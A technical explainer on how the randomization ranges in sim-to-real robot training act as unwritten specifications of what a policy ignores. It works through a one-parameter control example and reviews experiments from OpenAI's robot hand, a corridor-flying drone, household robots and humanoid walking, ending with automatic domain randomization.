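# Domain randomization ranges as implicit specifications of invariance in sim-to-real training

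## What a randomization range tells a policy

Domain randomization is a method for training robot controllers in simulation so that they also work on physical machines. During training, the simulated world varies at random, so one attempt may take place on a slippery table with a heavy block and the next on a rough table with a light one. The person setting up the training chooses what varies and within which limits. These limits, called randomization ranges, often take up only a few lines of code or a table in an appendix, and roboticists disagree about how to choose them. They largely determine which features of the world the finished controller will ignore and which it will depend on.

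### Training in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move. Given the positions and speeds of an arm and a block, and the torques at the arm's joints, it computes where the arm and block will be a few milliseconds later. The controller being trained is a policy, a function from what the robot has observed to what it does next. Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over an attempt, or episode. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. For example, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained an arm to push a puck to a target on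 a table. The reward was 0 at every step on which the puck was close enough to the target and −1 at every other step, so a policy earns a high return by getting the puck there soon and keeping it there.

Reinforcement learning needs millions of samples, far more than a physical robot can supply. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm, using computers that simulated about two years of experience per hour.

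No simulator matches the world exactly, and a policy trained only in simulation tends to do worse on the real machine, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, attribute it to physical effects that simulators leave out, wrong parameter estimates and the approximations of step-by-step computation. For example, simulators often have too little friction, so the resulting policy may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) adds two less obvious sources. Training may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot will meet, and the simulator's test of success may be wrong, as when it counts an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

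### The formal definition

Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the full list of a simulator's parameters: masses, friction coefficients, delays, textures, the position of the lamp. Once ξ has a value the simulated world is complete, and a policy π has an expected return in it, J(π, ξ). Conventional training picks one best guess for ξ and looks for the policy with the highest return there. Domain randomization replaces the guess with a probability distribution P_φ and looks for the policy with the highest return on average over draws from it:

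maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], where ξ ~ P_φ

The subscript φ (phi) stands for the numbers that the designer sets. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a later OpenAI project, most parameters have two, the lower and upper ends of the range. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version, in which the software draws each parameter's value uniformly from a closed interval at the start of each episode.

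The formula does not refer to the real robot. The hypothesis connecting them is that the distribution can produce the real world, which *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) writes as a probability greater than zero for the real world's parameters. If that holds, and if the policy has become invariant to the variations, acting the same way whichever values come up, then the real robot is one more sample from the distribution. A probability greater than zero is a weak condition, however. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value helps little when the distribution puts almost no weight near it.

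Because the formula averages over the range, a policy may do badly in one part of it if it gains enough elsewhere. Robust control, an older engineering tradition, designs for the worst case in a set of possible systems. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, contrast its guarantees and excessive caution with domain randomization, which gives up the guarantees and averages. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports a policy for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, that did well at low friction and significantly worse on average. The researchers suspect that averaging caused this. It can only be part of the explanation, since the policy with the best average over a range cannot also have a poor average over the same range. Presumably, learning settled early on a policy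 suited to the friction values where reward came easily. Whatever the cause, the choice of limits mattered, since a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 gave the robustness the researchers had expected and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 did not.

### What the designer decides

The symbol φ stands for many decisions, and some others do not appear in the formula. The most basic decision is whether to vary a parameter. Muratore and colleagues note that the mass of an idealized rolling ball does not affect the task, while the length of a pendulum is decisive for keeping it upright, and they recommend finding the parameters that matter before randomizing any. Peng and colleagues were less sparing and varied 95 parameters in their puck-pushing task.

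Each parameter then needs limits and a weighting between them. The weighting matters because two distributions with the same limits can produce quite different mixes of simulated conditions. For a factor between 0.3 and 3.0, a uniform draw falls below 0.95 about a quarter of the time, while a log-uniform draw, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, does so half the time.

Correlations between parameters get less attention. According to Muratore and colleagues, the vast majority of methods draw every parameter independently, but real properties are often correlated. Rubber, for example, has both a recognizable look and high friction. A distribution that pairs any appearance with any friction trains the policy not to use appearance to predict grip, even though appearance is a useful predictor in most kitchens. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning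 for Robotics*, warns that implausible combinations can "teach the wrong invariances".

How often the software redraws a value determines whether a policy can infer it. Peng and colleagues held masses and damping constant for a whole episode but redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. A policy can learn about a fixed mass from how the puck moves, but it can't predict independent noise from the noise at earlier steps. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it really varies, so that an object keeps its mass within an episode while motor response drifts slowly with temperature and wear. Muratore and colleagues illustrate what can otherwise go wrong with a stack of cubes whose sizes change at every step, so that the cubes lose contact or run into each other and the stack moves for no physical reason. Redrawing values faster than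 they really vary can still help, however. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), redrawing the background and the camera pose at every frame raised real-world success by roughly 3 to 8 percent, although neither changes so abruptly in a real room.

The designer also chooses what the policy observes. Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld their robot hand's fingertip touch sensors and joint angle sensors from the policy. The touch sensors measure fluid pressure in a small balloon, which depends on temperature and the weather as well as on contact, and the team judged this too difficult to simulate. Withholding a sensor is the most thorough way to make a policy invariant to its readings, because the policy cannot react to readings it never receives.

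Anything not randomized stays fixed in the simulator, and the policy may come to rely on it. Some of these constants are deliberate. Mehta and colleagues write that domain randomization may alter almost any element of the task but leaves the reward alone, so it cannot correct a wrong test of success. Others are limits of the software. In the simulator of Andrychowicz and colleagues, torque acts directly on the finger joints and all contacts are rigid. Tendons move the real fingers, and real surfaces give a little. Because the simulator has no tendons, changing its parameters cannot reproduce their effect. The team compensated with generic disturbances: delays, noise in the actions, a simple model of slack in the motors, and small random forces on the block.

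### Reading a range table

The physics ranges for that hand fit into seven rows. Five of them follow, each with its meaning as an instruction to the policy.

| Parameter | Variation around the simulator's standard value | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object dimensions | multiply by 0.95 to 1.05, uniform | Count on the size of this block. |
| Masses of the object and the robot's links | multiply by 0.5 to 1.5, uniform | Cope with a threefold spread in weight. |
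| Surface friction | multiply by 0.7 to 1.3, uniform | Expect moderate differences in grip. |
| Joint damping | multiply by 0.3 to 3.0, log-uniform | Assume very little about how freely the joints move. |
| Gravity, each coordinate | add a Gaussian term, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² | Do not assume that the hand is exactly level. |

The rows differ in width partly, presumably, because some quantities are easier to measure than others. A ruler can measure the size of a block, but no comparable tool exists for the damping in a tendon-driven finger. The gravity row is the least obvious. Tilting the hand's mount by about 2.3 degrees would produce a sideways pull of 0.4 m/s², so the row prepares the policy for a slightly crooked installation. A tilt of 30 degrees would produce a sideways pull of 4.9 m/s², about twelve standard deviations out, so the row excludes that angle without anyone having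 to forbid it explicitly.

Ranges for appearance work in the same way. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, publish a longer table for a household robot that learns in simulated kitchens. Its policy imitates demonstrations from a motion planner instead of maximizing a reward, but the ranges still determine what varies across the training data. Objects can take any colour, with red, green and blue each between 0 and 1, while the robot's own channels run only from 0 to 0.1, which is close to black. A mug's colour therefore predicts nothing about what to do, but the policy can rely on seeing dark arms in every image. Wrapping the arms in white tape would create a scene unlike any in training. Objects weigh between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms, less than a full one-litre bottle of water. Baik and Lee did not isolate the effect of individual factors, so it is unknown which of these ranges the robot's success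 depends on.

### Ignoring, inferring and compromising

A table of ranges does not by itself determine how a policy will respond to a parameter that varies. The policy may ignore it. This does no harm when the parameter is a nuisance variable, meaning that the right action does not depend on it. For example, the colour of the wall does not affect how to grip a mug.

When the right action depends on the parameter, the parameter is a task variable, and the policy does best to adapt by inferring its value and adjusting. Sometimes a single observation is enough, as when a camera image shows how high the table is. An object's weight is harder to see, but Andrychowicz and colleagues reasoned that the first moments of handling the object can reveal it. They therefore gave their policy a memory, which a policy needs to learn hidden quantities from experience.

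When the right action depends on the parameter and the policy cannot find out its value, training produces a compromise, a single way of acting that is tolerable across the range and ideal at hardly any point in it. Lee describes the result as favouring actions that are safe everywhere, with conservative behaviour even on the nominal robot. A compromise looks the same as harmlessly ignoring the parameter, because in both cases the policy acts the same way at every value. Only a comparison with a controller built for one particular value shows the lost performance. The same threefold spread in mass may produce adaptation in a policy with memory and a compromise in one without.

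### A worked example

A system with a single unknown number shows the compromise exactly. Let x be an error, say the distance between a cart and the spot where it should stand, measured at regular moments. Left alone, the error multiplies by a at every step. The controller adds a correction u, so the next error x′ is

x′ = a·x + u

The policy observes only the current error x and applies a correction proportional to it, u = −k·x, so training only has to find the gain k. Substituting gives x′ = (a − k)·x. Each step multiplies the error by a − k, so the error dies out if a − k is between −1 and 1 and grows without limit if it is outside that range. The designer draws the simulator parameter a uniformly from 0.8 to 2.4.

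A designer who knew a would set k equal to it and remove the error in one step. Here a single k has to serve for the whole range. The slowest correction occurs at one of the ends, where the factors have sizes |0.8 − k| and |2.4 − k|. Moving k toward one end improves matters there and worsens them at the other, so the best that can happen in the worst case is for the two to be equal. That gives k = 1.6, with a factor of 0.8 at both ends and a smaller one in between. Domain randomization optimizes an average and not the worst case, but in this example the two agree. The average of (a − k)², which is the mean squared error one step after starting at x = 1, is smallest when k is the mean of a, and that is also 1.6. (Charging for the size of the correction as well, as the linear-quadratic problems of Nguyen-Le and Matni do, would pull the gain somewhat lower.)

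| Value of a on the machine | Size of the factor per step, k = 1.6 | Size of the error after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Suppose the real machine has a = 1. A controller built for that value would bring the error to 0 in one step. The randomized one leaves 60 percent of the error after the first step, with the sign reversed, so the cart overshoots and swings back and forth as it settles. It performs worse on this machine because it must also handle a = 2.4, a value the machine never comes near. A gain of 1.6 controls any a between 0.6 and 2.6, so the controller also works up to 0.2 beyond either end of the range, although nobody specified that margin. At a = 2.7 the factor is 1.1 and the system diverges.

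The limits of a range don't determine the controller on their own, because the weights on the values between them also matter. A log-uniform distribution over the same interval, 0.8 to 2.4, makes low values of a more common. This lowers both the mean and the gain that minimizes the mean squared error to 1.46. The factor at a = 2.4 rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the margin above the range shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.06.

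No fixed gain can stabilize every system in an interval that is 2 or more wide, because both end factors have to be smaller than 1. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a is either −1.1 or 1.1. Every fixed gain fails on at least one of the two, but a controller that also uses the previous value of x can stabilize both. Mathematical treatments often exclude such ranges by assumption. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) assumes that some gain stabilizes every system in the distribution, and notes that this can hold when the systems are similar enough.

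### Ranges as an unwritten specification

An engineering specification sets out what a product must do and under which conditions. In the example, the numbers 0.8 and 2.4 and the word "uniform" supply much of that specification. Together with the form of the controller and the measure of error, they determine k, which determines what the cart will do at every value of a, inside the range and outside it. Getting a quicker response at a = 1 would require changing one of these ingredients, because there is no separate instruction for a = 1. The same is true of the tilted hand and the white tape, except that with a neural network nobody can calculate the consequences by arithmetic. Fujinami and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe the effect of the randomization distribution on the resulting policy as not well understood.

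In other respects, a range is not like a specification. Nobody states it as a requirement. The range implies that a cart with a = 1 may overshoot by 60 percent, but no designer wrote that down or agreed to it. Muratore and colleagues call the details of randomization crucial and note that they are rarely discussed. Mehta and colleagues describe how people often set ranges by trial and error, adjusting the limits each time a policy fails on the robot, without insight into how the settings affect what the policy learns. Limits set this way reflect what happened to work, which may differ from what anyone needed. A range also doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed within it. The Half Cheetah policy trained over a range of friction values and still did poorly over much of it.

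Nothing checks the range once the robot is in use. The limits 0.8 and 2.4 stay in the training code. The robot receives only the gain of 1.6, and its controller multiplies by 1.6 whether a is 1 or 2.7. Unless the operator has a written list of operating conditions to compare the machine against, the first sign that a lies outside the range may be an error that grows by a tenth at every step.

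## The case for varying everything widely

Training on values of a up to 2.4 produced a cart controller that fails at 2.7. The most direct remedy is to widen the range, and many roboticists do this for everything in the simulation. They reason that nobody can measure a real corridor or a real robot hand exactly, so the simulation should vary enough to include the real one. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) wrote in *CAD2RL* that "the wider we vary the parameters in simulation", the more likely the training scenes are to include properties of the real world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave the idea its best-known form in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, writing that with enough variability, the real world may look to the trained network like "just another variation".

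### Corridors and checkerboards

Sadeghi and Levine trained a small drone to fly along corridors without hitting anything, using a single camera. The policy divides each image into a 41 by 41 grid and steers toward one cell. It learned in nine hand-modelled simulated hallways. Sadeghi and Levine randomized the wall textures, such as wood, carpet or stone, and varied the lights, the furniture, and the height and orientation of the camera. They kept the nine floor plans and the flying speed fixed, and they list no variation in how the drone responds to a command.

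They then flew real drones in two university buildings. In the first, the policy covered 164 metres with six collisions, or one every 27 metres. In the second, which had narrower corridors, glossy walls and stronger air currents, it covered 55 metres with four collisions. A simpler policy, trained only to recognize free space within one metre, collided about twice as often. But both policies were trained in the randomized hallways, so the flights don't show what randomization contributed.

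Sadeghi and Levine tested how well networks could mark which pixels showed free space in 620 real corridor images. A network trained on nine randomized hallways beat one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of a corridor in one of the test buildings. The scan covered only one corridor, so the second result may be partly due to the number of floor plans as well as the random textures.

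Tobin and colleagues used less realistic scenes to train a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. Every surface had a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard pattern. They also varied the lights, the object's position and the number of other objects on the table, from 0 to 10, and moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. They kept the object's shape and size and the table's height fixed, so the network only had to find a position on a known plane. Training did not prepare it for a taller table, which would break that assumption.

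The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real images but only 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones, so real images were not entirely equivalent to another sample from the simulator. A robot using two of the most consistent detectors and ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

The benefit of randomization depended on varying the things that would change in the real scene. When Tobin and colleagues trained with fewer than 1,000 different textures, accuracy fell significantly. Training without extra objects in the simulated scenes raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, while leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

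### OpenAI's block-turning hand

Colours and lights do not affect how a block slips between two fingers. Andrychowicz and colleagues extended randomization from appearance to contact physics, using a robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations in a row.

The table in the previous section lists five of the seven physics ranges. The other two multiplied the motors' response strength by 0.75 to 1.5 and shifted the joint limits by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees. Other disturbances stood in for effects missing from the simulation. In each episode, every motor had a 50 percent chance of acting one step, or 80 milliseconds, late. The fingertip markers that a motion-capture system used to track the hand occasionally vanished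 for a second. The chance of a random force on the block at any step varied between episodes from 0.1 to 10 percent.

A separate network estimated the block's pose from three cameras, and its training images were randomized over their own ranges. The robot could be any colour, four to six lights shone from anywhere above, and image contrast varied from 50 to 150 percent. But the cameras moved by no more than 1.5 millimetres, and the hue of the block's faces varied by only 1 percent. The team presumably kept the hue nearly fixed because the colours of the faces help show which way the block is turned. Tobin's network, which had to find only a position and not an orientation, could do without colour.

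Andrychowicz and colleagues used measurements to set the centres of the ranges, and set the widths by hand, using their judgement. To find the centres, they moved each finger to its limits and back and forth for a few minutes, then adjusted 264 simulator values until the simulated joints followed the recorded ones. They report that sensible centres mattered even with a lot of randomization around them.

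To find out which randomizations mattered, the team trained separate policies with groups of them removed and ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Removed from training | How the hand located the block | Median rotations in a row | Best and worst trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 13 | 50 and 1 |
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 8.5 | 45 and 1 |
| Physics ranges | Motion capture | 2 | 7 and 1 |
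| Disturbances for missing effects | Motion capture | 2 | 16 and 0 |
| All randomization | Motion capture | 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Nothing | Cameras | 11.5 | 46 and 1 |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 3.5 | 20 and 0 |

The drop from 13 to 2 is large, even with ten trials per policy and results that range from 1 to 50. The drop from 13 to 8.5 is less convincing. Motion capture has little noise, which may explain why training with noise helped more when the hand relied on cameras. The experiment is good evidence for randomizing physics at all, but much weaker evidence about how wide the ranges should be, because the team removed whole groups of randomizations and did not compare, say, a friction range of 0.7 to 1.3 with one of 0.9 to 1.1.

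The best policy also performed much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. A policy trained on an eight-sided prism, using the ranges designed for the block, reached a median of 30 in simulation and 5 on the real hand. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The team suspected this was because it had not varied any parameter related to rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand.

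### Why realism is not required

A policy may come to rely on anything that stays fixed in training, including the simulator's errors. Random variation prevents this. In Tobin's scenes, colour and lighting carried no information about where the object was, so the network could reduce its error only by using shape and position in the image. The checkerboards did not have to look like real wood for this to work.

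There is also a practical argument for varying physics widely. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), its announcement of the robot hand, points out that friction, damping and rolling resistance are cumbersome to measure and change as the robot wears. A range that already includes the worn hand stays valid after a single measured value would be out of date. The announcement describes the simulation as designed for variety of experience rather than maximum realism.

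Muratore and colleagues distinguish two ways to understand randomization. It can be a form of regularization, which keeps a policy from fitting the details of any one simulation, or the distribution can represent the designer's uncertainty about the real machine. OpenAI uses both interpretations, but the two imply different limits on the ranges. A range that represents uncertainty should be as wide as that uncertainty, while regularization can justify unrealistic scenes, such as one with a checkerboard sky.

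A later experiment qualifies the early results on appearance. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) compared simple computer-generated textures with a library of high-quality ones for locating a cube in real images. The high-quality textures gave much lower errors, but they were also more varied, so the result is compatible with the view that variety matters and realism does not. The width of the lighting ranges made little difference.

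### What coverage assumes

The view depends on the hypothesis from the previous section that the distribution can produce the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved what follows if it holds. They describe the simulator as a set U of simulated worlds, one for each setting of its parameters, and assume that one of them, M*, behaves exactly like the real environment. Nobody knows which one it is. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is then

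Gap(π) = (best possible return in M*) − (return of π in M*)

Suppose that training finds the policy with the best average return over U and that this policy can remember what has happened so far. Chen and colleagues show that, under some conditions on U, the policy's gap over H steps grows only about as fast as the square root of H, while the largest possible loss is about H. Over 10,000 steps, the square root is 100, or 1 percent of the largest possible loss, although the bound can include a large constant factor. The gap grows even more slowly if U contains a limited number of worlds that the policy can clearly tell apart.

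This strongly supports the view, because the other members of U do not have to be realistic. The conditions are demanding, though. One is that the policy can get from any state to any other in a bounded time on average in every simulated world. This holds for a robot arm that can always move back, but not for a hand that has dropped its block. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

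Coverage combines two assumptions. The first is that every real parameter lies inside its range, which becomes harder to satisfy as parameters are added. The puck-pushing experiment of Peng and colleagues used 95 ranges. If each had a 95 percent chance of containing its true value, independently of the others, the chance that all 95 did would be less than 1 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, it would be 91 percent. This is a good argument for wide ranges, since a designer who doesn't know where the true values lie can raise those chances only by widening the ranges.

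The second assumption is that the real world differs from the simulation only in ways the simulator can express. Widening ranges doesn't help with an effect that has no parameter. Sadeghi and Levine's drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. The textures on the simulated walls included glass, but no training hallway contained a reflective door. The simulated robot hand had no screw holes, and the real hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the block caught in one. The computer running the policy is also part of the real system. OpenAI noticed that one engineer consistently got better results from the same policy, and traced the difference to a faster laptop, which hid a timing bug.

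Generic disturbances partly help with this second problem. The random forces, delays and other effects added to the hand did not reproduce tendons or soft fingertips, yet removing them hurt performance as much as removing the physics ranges. Strict coverage also seems unnecessary for appearance. Tobin's training images used flat colours, gradients and checkerboards, so they almost certainly did not include the look of a real laboratory with tape and wires on the floor. The detector still worked there because it had learned to ignore surface appearance in general. Friction cannot be ignored in the same way, because the right grip depends on it.

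### Wide ranges in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomization has since become routine. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls it the most established way to close the visual part of the sim-to-real gap. The household robot of Baik and Lee shows how large a hand-written recipe can now be. Besides the colours and masses described earlier, their table includes:

| What varies | Range or number of variants |
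|---|---|
| Kitchen layouts | 5 |
| Wall, cabinet and floor materials | 33, 21 and 18 |
| Mugs, bowls and bottles | 80, 40 and 20 |
| Cabinet height | mean 0.85 m, standard deviation 0.03 m |
| Camera position | standard deviation 3 cm |
| Camera rotation | −5 to 5 degrees |
| Friction of objects while still | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Brightness of the light | about 0.35 to 2.8 times normal |
| Robot's starting place | anywhere in the room without a collision |

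Most of these ranges are wide, but the range of cabinet heights is narrow. A counter at 95 centimetres is more than three standard deviations above the mean, so kitchens built for tall cooks would almost never appear in training.

Baik and Lee tested the policy, which was trained without real data, in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a real home. It completed 54.4 percent of the subgoals on average, more than a comparison model fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. With 200 demonstrations, the comparison model reached 67.8 percent in the kitchen where people had recorded them, but 21.3 percent in the pantry and 29 percent in the home. Baik and Lee credit the broader variation of the simulated data. The amount of data also differed, since their policy learned from about 200,000 simulated attempts. They also calibrated the robot first, which reduced the average mismatch between its real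 and simulated hand positions from 83 to 13 millimetres.

Humanoid walking relies on the same approach. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes training one policy on thousands of simulated humanoids, each with different physical parameters, and running it unchanged on ten real ones. Fast torque feedback on the robots corrected some of the errors in the motor model, so the transfer did not depend on randomization alone. The announcement does not report the randomization ranges or a failure rate.

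Research groups publish their ranges, and many of the numbers are the same. *PHUMA* (2025), *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) list identical friction limits. *SSR* (2026), on walking over difficult terrain, and *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) list different ones.

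| Work | Friction range | Another range from the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| *PHUMA* | 0.3 to 1.6 static, 0.3 to 1.2 dynamic | a push every 1 to 3 seconds |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | the same | torso mass: −1 to +2 kg |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | the same | hand mass: 0 to +1 kg |
| *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* | the same | joint stiffness: 80 to 500 |
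| *SSR* | 0.2 to 1.25 | mass of the base: −2 to +12.5 kg |
| *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* | 0.2 to 0.6 | mass of each link: ±2 percent |

*PHUMA* took its ranges from an earlier system called BeyondMimic, and the other three may also derive from it. Static friction resists the start of sliding, and dynamic friction, which is normally lower, acts once a foot slides. If the software draws both independently from the shared limits, dynamic friction exceeds static friction in about 35 percent of draws. On this section's view, these implausible floors do no harm as long as training also includes the real floor. The last two rows matter more to an operator, because a friction coefficient of 0.9 is ordinary for *SSR* but well outside the range in the last row.

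Researchers now also use wide ranges for faster movement. *Push the Limit* (2026) trains a sprinting humanoid on rough, wavy and sloping ground, with mass changes of up to 5 kilograms and sudden pushes of up to 1 metre per second.

Two other results from 2026 bear on whether variation in simulation is enough by itself. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports 79.2 percent success on real object-handling tasks after training only in simulation, more than double the rate of the strongest competing model. Its engine is restricted to rigid and jointed objects, which it can simulate accurately, so the second half of the coverage assumption determined which tasks the project took on. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, added 4,556 real images to 45,225 simulated ones and classified real corridor scenes correctly about 91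 percent of the time, well above the accuracy from training on either kind alone. Their simulated images came from one indoor environment, so this is a weak test of very wide variation. OpenAI had earlier found no lasting benefit from mixing real images into the training of the hand's vision network.

### Setting the ranges by hand

People who use wide ranges acknowledge that the ranges are hard to choose. Irpan (2019), in a blog post about OpenAI's hand, notes that a designer has to tune both the list of parameters and the limits of each. The policy needs enough variation to cope with the real world, but too much may keep it from learning the task. OpenAI's team describes the same dilemma in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*.

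Choosing ranges by trial and error is slow because each trial requires training a new policy. Training the block-turning policy with full randomization took about 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Trying just two widths for each of the seven physics parameters, in every combination, would take 128 training runs, or almost nine months on that system. Each policy would then need a test on the real hand, where ten trials of the same policy ranged from 1 rotation to 50. The hand also broke repeatedly, and repairs often changed it, so scores from different weeks were not strictly comparable. Copying a published table avoids most of this work, which may be why the same friction limits keep appearing in humanoid papers. A year after the block-turning hand, OpenAI addressed the problem with an algorithm that widens each range for as long as the policy keeps performing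 well.

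## Letting the training process widen the ranges

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR). Training starts in a single simulation, matched to the real hand as closely as the team could, and the algorithm then widens the ranges, so nobody has to choose their widths.

OpenAI wanted to avoid manual tuning, which had taken months for the block-turning hand, and to use much wider ranges than a person would be willing to set. A neural network has limited capacity, so it cannot memorize a separate technique for each simulated world if there are enough different ones. OpenAI hypothesized that a policy with memory would instead learn to identify the kind of world it was in and adjust, and that this skill would transfer to the real hand. A later section covers the tests of the hand's memory.

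### One edge at a time

Every physical range starts with zero width, at the calibrated value. From then on, about half of the episodes are ordinary training, with every parameter drawn from its current range. The other half also test the ranges:

1. The software picks one parameter at random, and either the lower or the upper end of its range.
2. It fixes the parameter at exactly that value and draws all the others from their ranges as usual.
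3. The policy attempts the task, and the software adds its number of successes to a list kept for that end of that range.
4. When the list holds 240 results, the software averages them and empties the list. If the average is 20 or more, the end moves outward by one step. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward by one step. Otherwise the end stays where it is.

A policy passes the test by averaging 20 successes per episode, out of a maximum of 50. The policy also learns from the test episodes, so about half of its training happens with one parameter at an extreme of its range.

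To track the overall width of the ranges, OpenAI used a measure called ADR entropy:

entropy = (1/d) · Σ log(high − low)

Here d is the number of parameters, and the sum runs over all of them. The logarithm is natural, so the entropy is in nats per dimension. Doubling the width of every range raises the entropy by log 2, or about 0.69. At the start, when the widths are zero, the entropy is minus infinity.

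The following made-up example has two parameters, friction and mass, each expressed as a multiple of its calibrated value. The step is 0.1, and training has already widened both ranges a little.

| Test | Average successes | Friction range afterwards | Mass range afterwards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first test | – | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −1.26 |
| Friction fixed at 0.8 | 26 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −1.15 |
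| Mass fixed at 1.1 | 22 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.2 | −0.95 |
| Friction fixed at 0.7 | 9 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.2 | −1.06 |

The entropy after the second update, for example, is (log 0.5 + log 0.3)/2 = −0.95. In the last test, the policy fails to handle a slippery block that may now also be heavier, so the friction range shrinks back. If the friction test had come before the mass range widened, the policy might have passed, so the order of the tests can affect which ranges end up wide.

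### Block-turning with manual and automatic ranges

OpenAI tested ADR on the block-turning task from 2018. It trained one policy with the old hand-set ranges and another with ADR, using the same network and settings and about 14 days of training for each. It also tested earlier snapshots of the ADR policy and two ADR policies from much longer and larger training runs. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

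| Training | Entropy | Average successes in simulation | Average on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| ADR, 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
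| ADR, longest-trained version | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The ± figures are standard errors. All simulation scores come from the manual ranges, on which no ADR policy had trained directly. The manual policy scored slightly higher there than the ADR policy with equal training, but had only a fifth as many successes on the real hand. A high simulation score within hand-set ranges was therefore a poor predictor of performance on the real hand.

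With equal training, the difference between 13.3 and 2.7 is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. But the manual ranges were a weak baseline. OpenAI had designed them for its 2018 hand and simulator and did not retune them after changing both. The original 2018 policy averaged 18.8 successes on the old hand, more than the 13.3 that ADR reached in two weeks, but only 4.0 on the modified hand. The experiment is good evidence that ADR can handle changed hardware without manual retuning, which matters for a hand that breaks often, but it doesn't show that ADR beats ranges newly tuned for the same robot.

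The longest-trained version beat the old record, 32.0 to 18.8, though with ten trials each the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. OpenAI attributes the improvement down the table to growing entropy, but training time grew too. The first three ADR rows are also snapshots of a single run, so these rows alone can't separate the two explanations. The equal-time comparison is more informative because the manual policy trained for just as long.

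ADR made much less difference to vision. OpenAI also used it to train the network that estimates the block's position and orientation from camera images. ADR widened a range when at least 70 percent of simulated images met the accuracy targets and narrowed it when fewer than 30 percent did. On real images, the average orientation error fell from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees and the position error from 8.5 to 7.9 millimetres. Presumably the manual ranges for colours and lights were already wide enough.

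### The Rubik's cube

The same hand then had to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A cube is much harder to simulate than a block because its 26 visible pieces rub against each other and jam when a face is slightly out of line. OpenAI built a model with 66 joints, matched it only roughly to a real cube, and relied on ADR to cover the remaining uncertainty. An existing solver chose the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face a quarter turn or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

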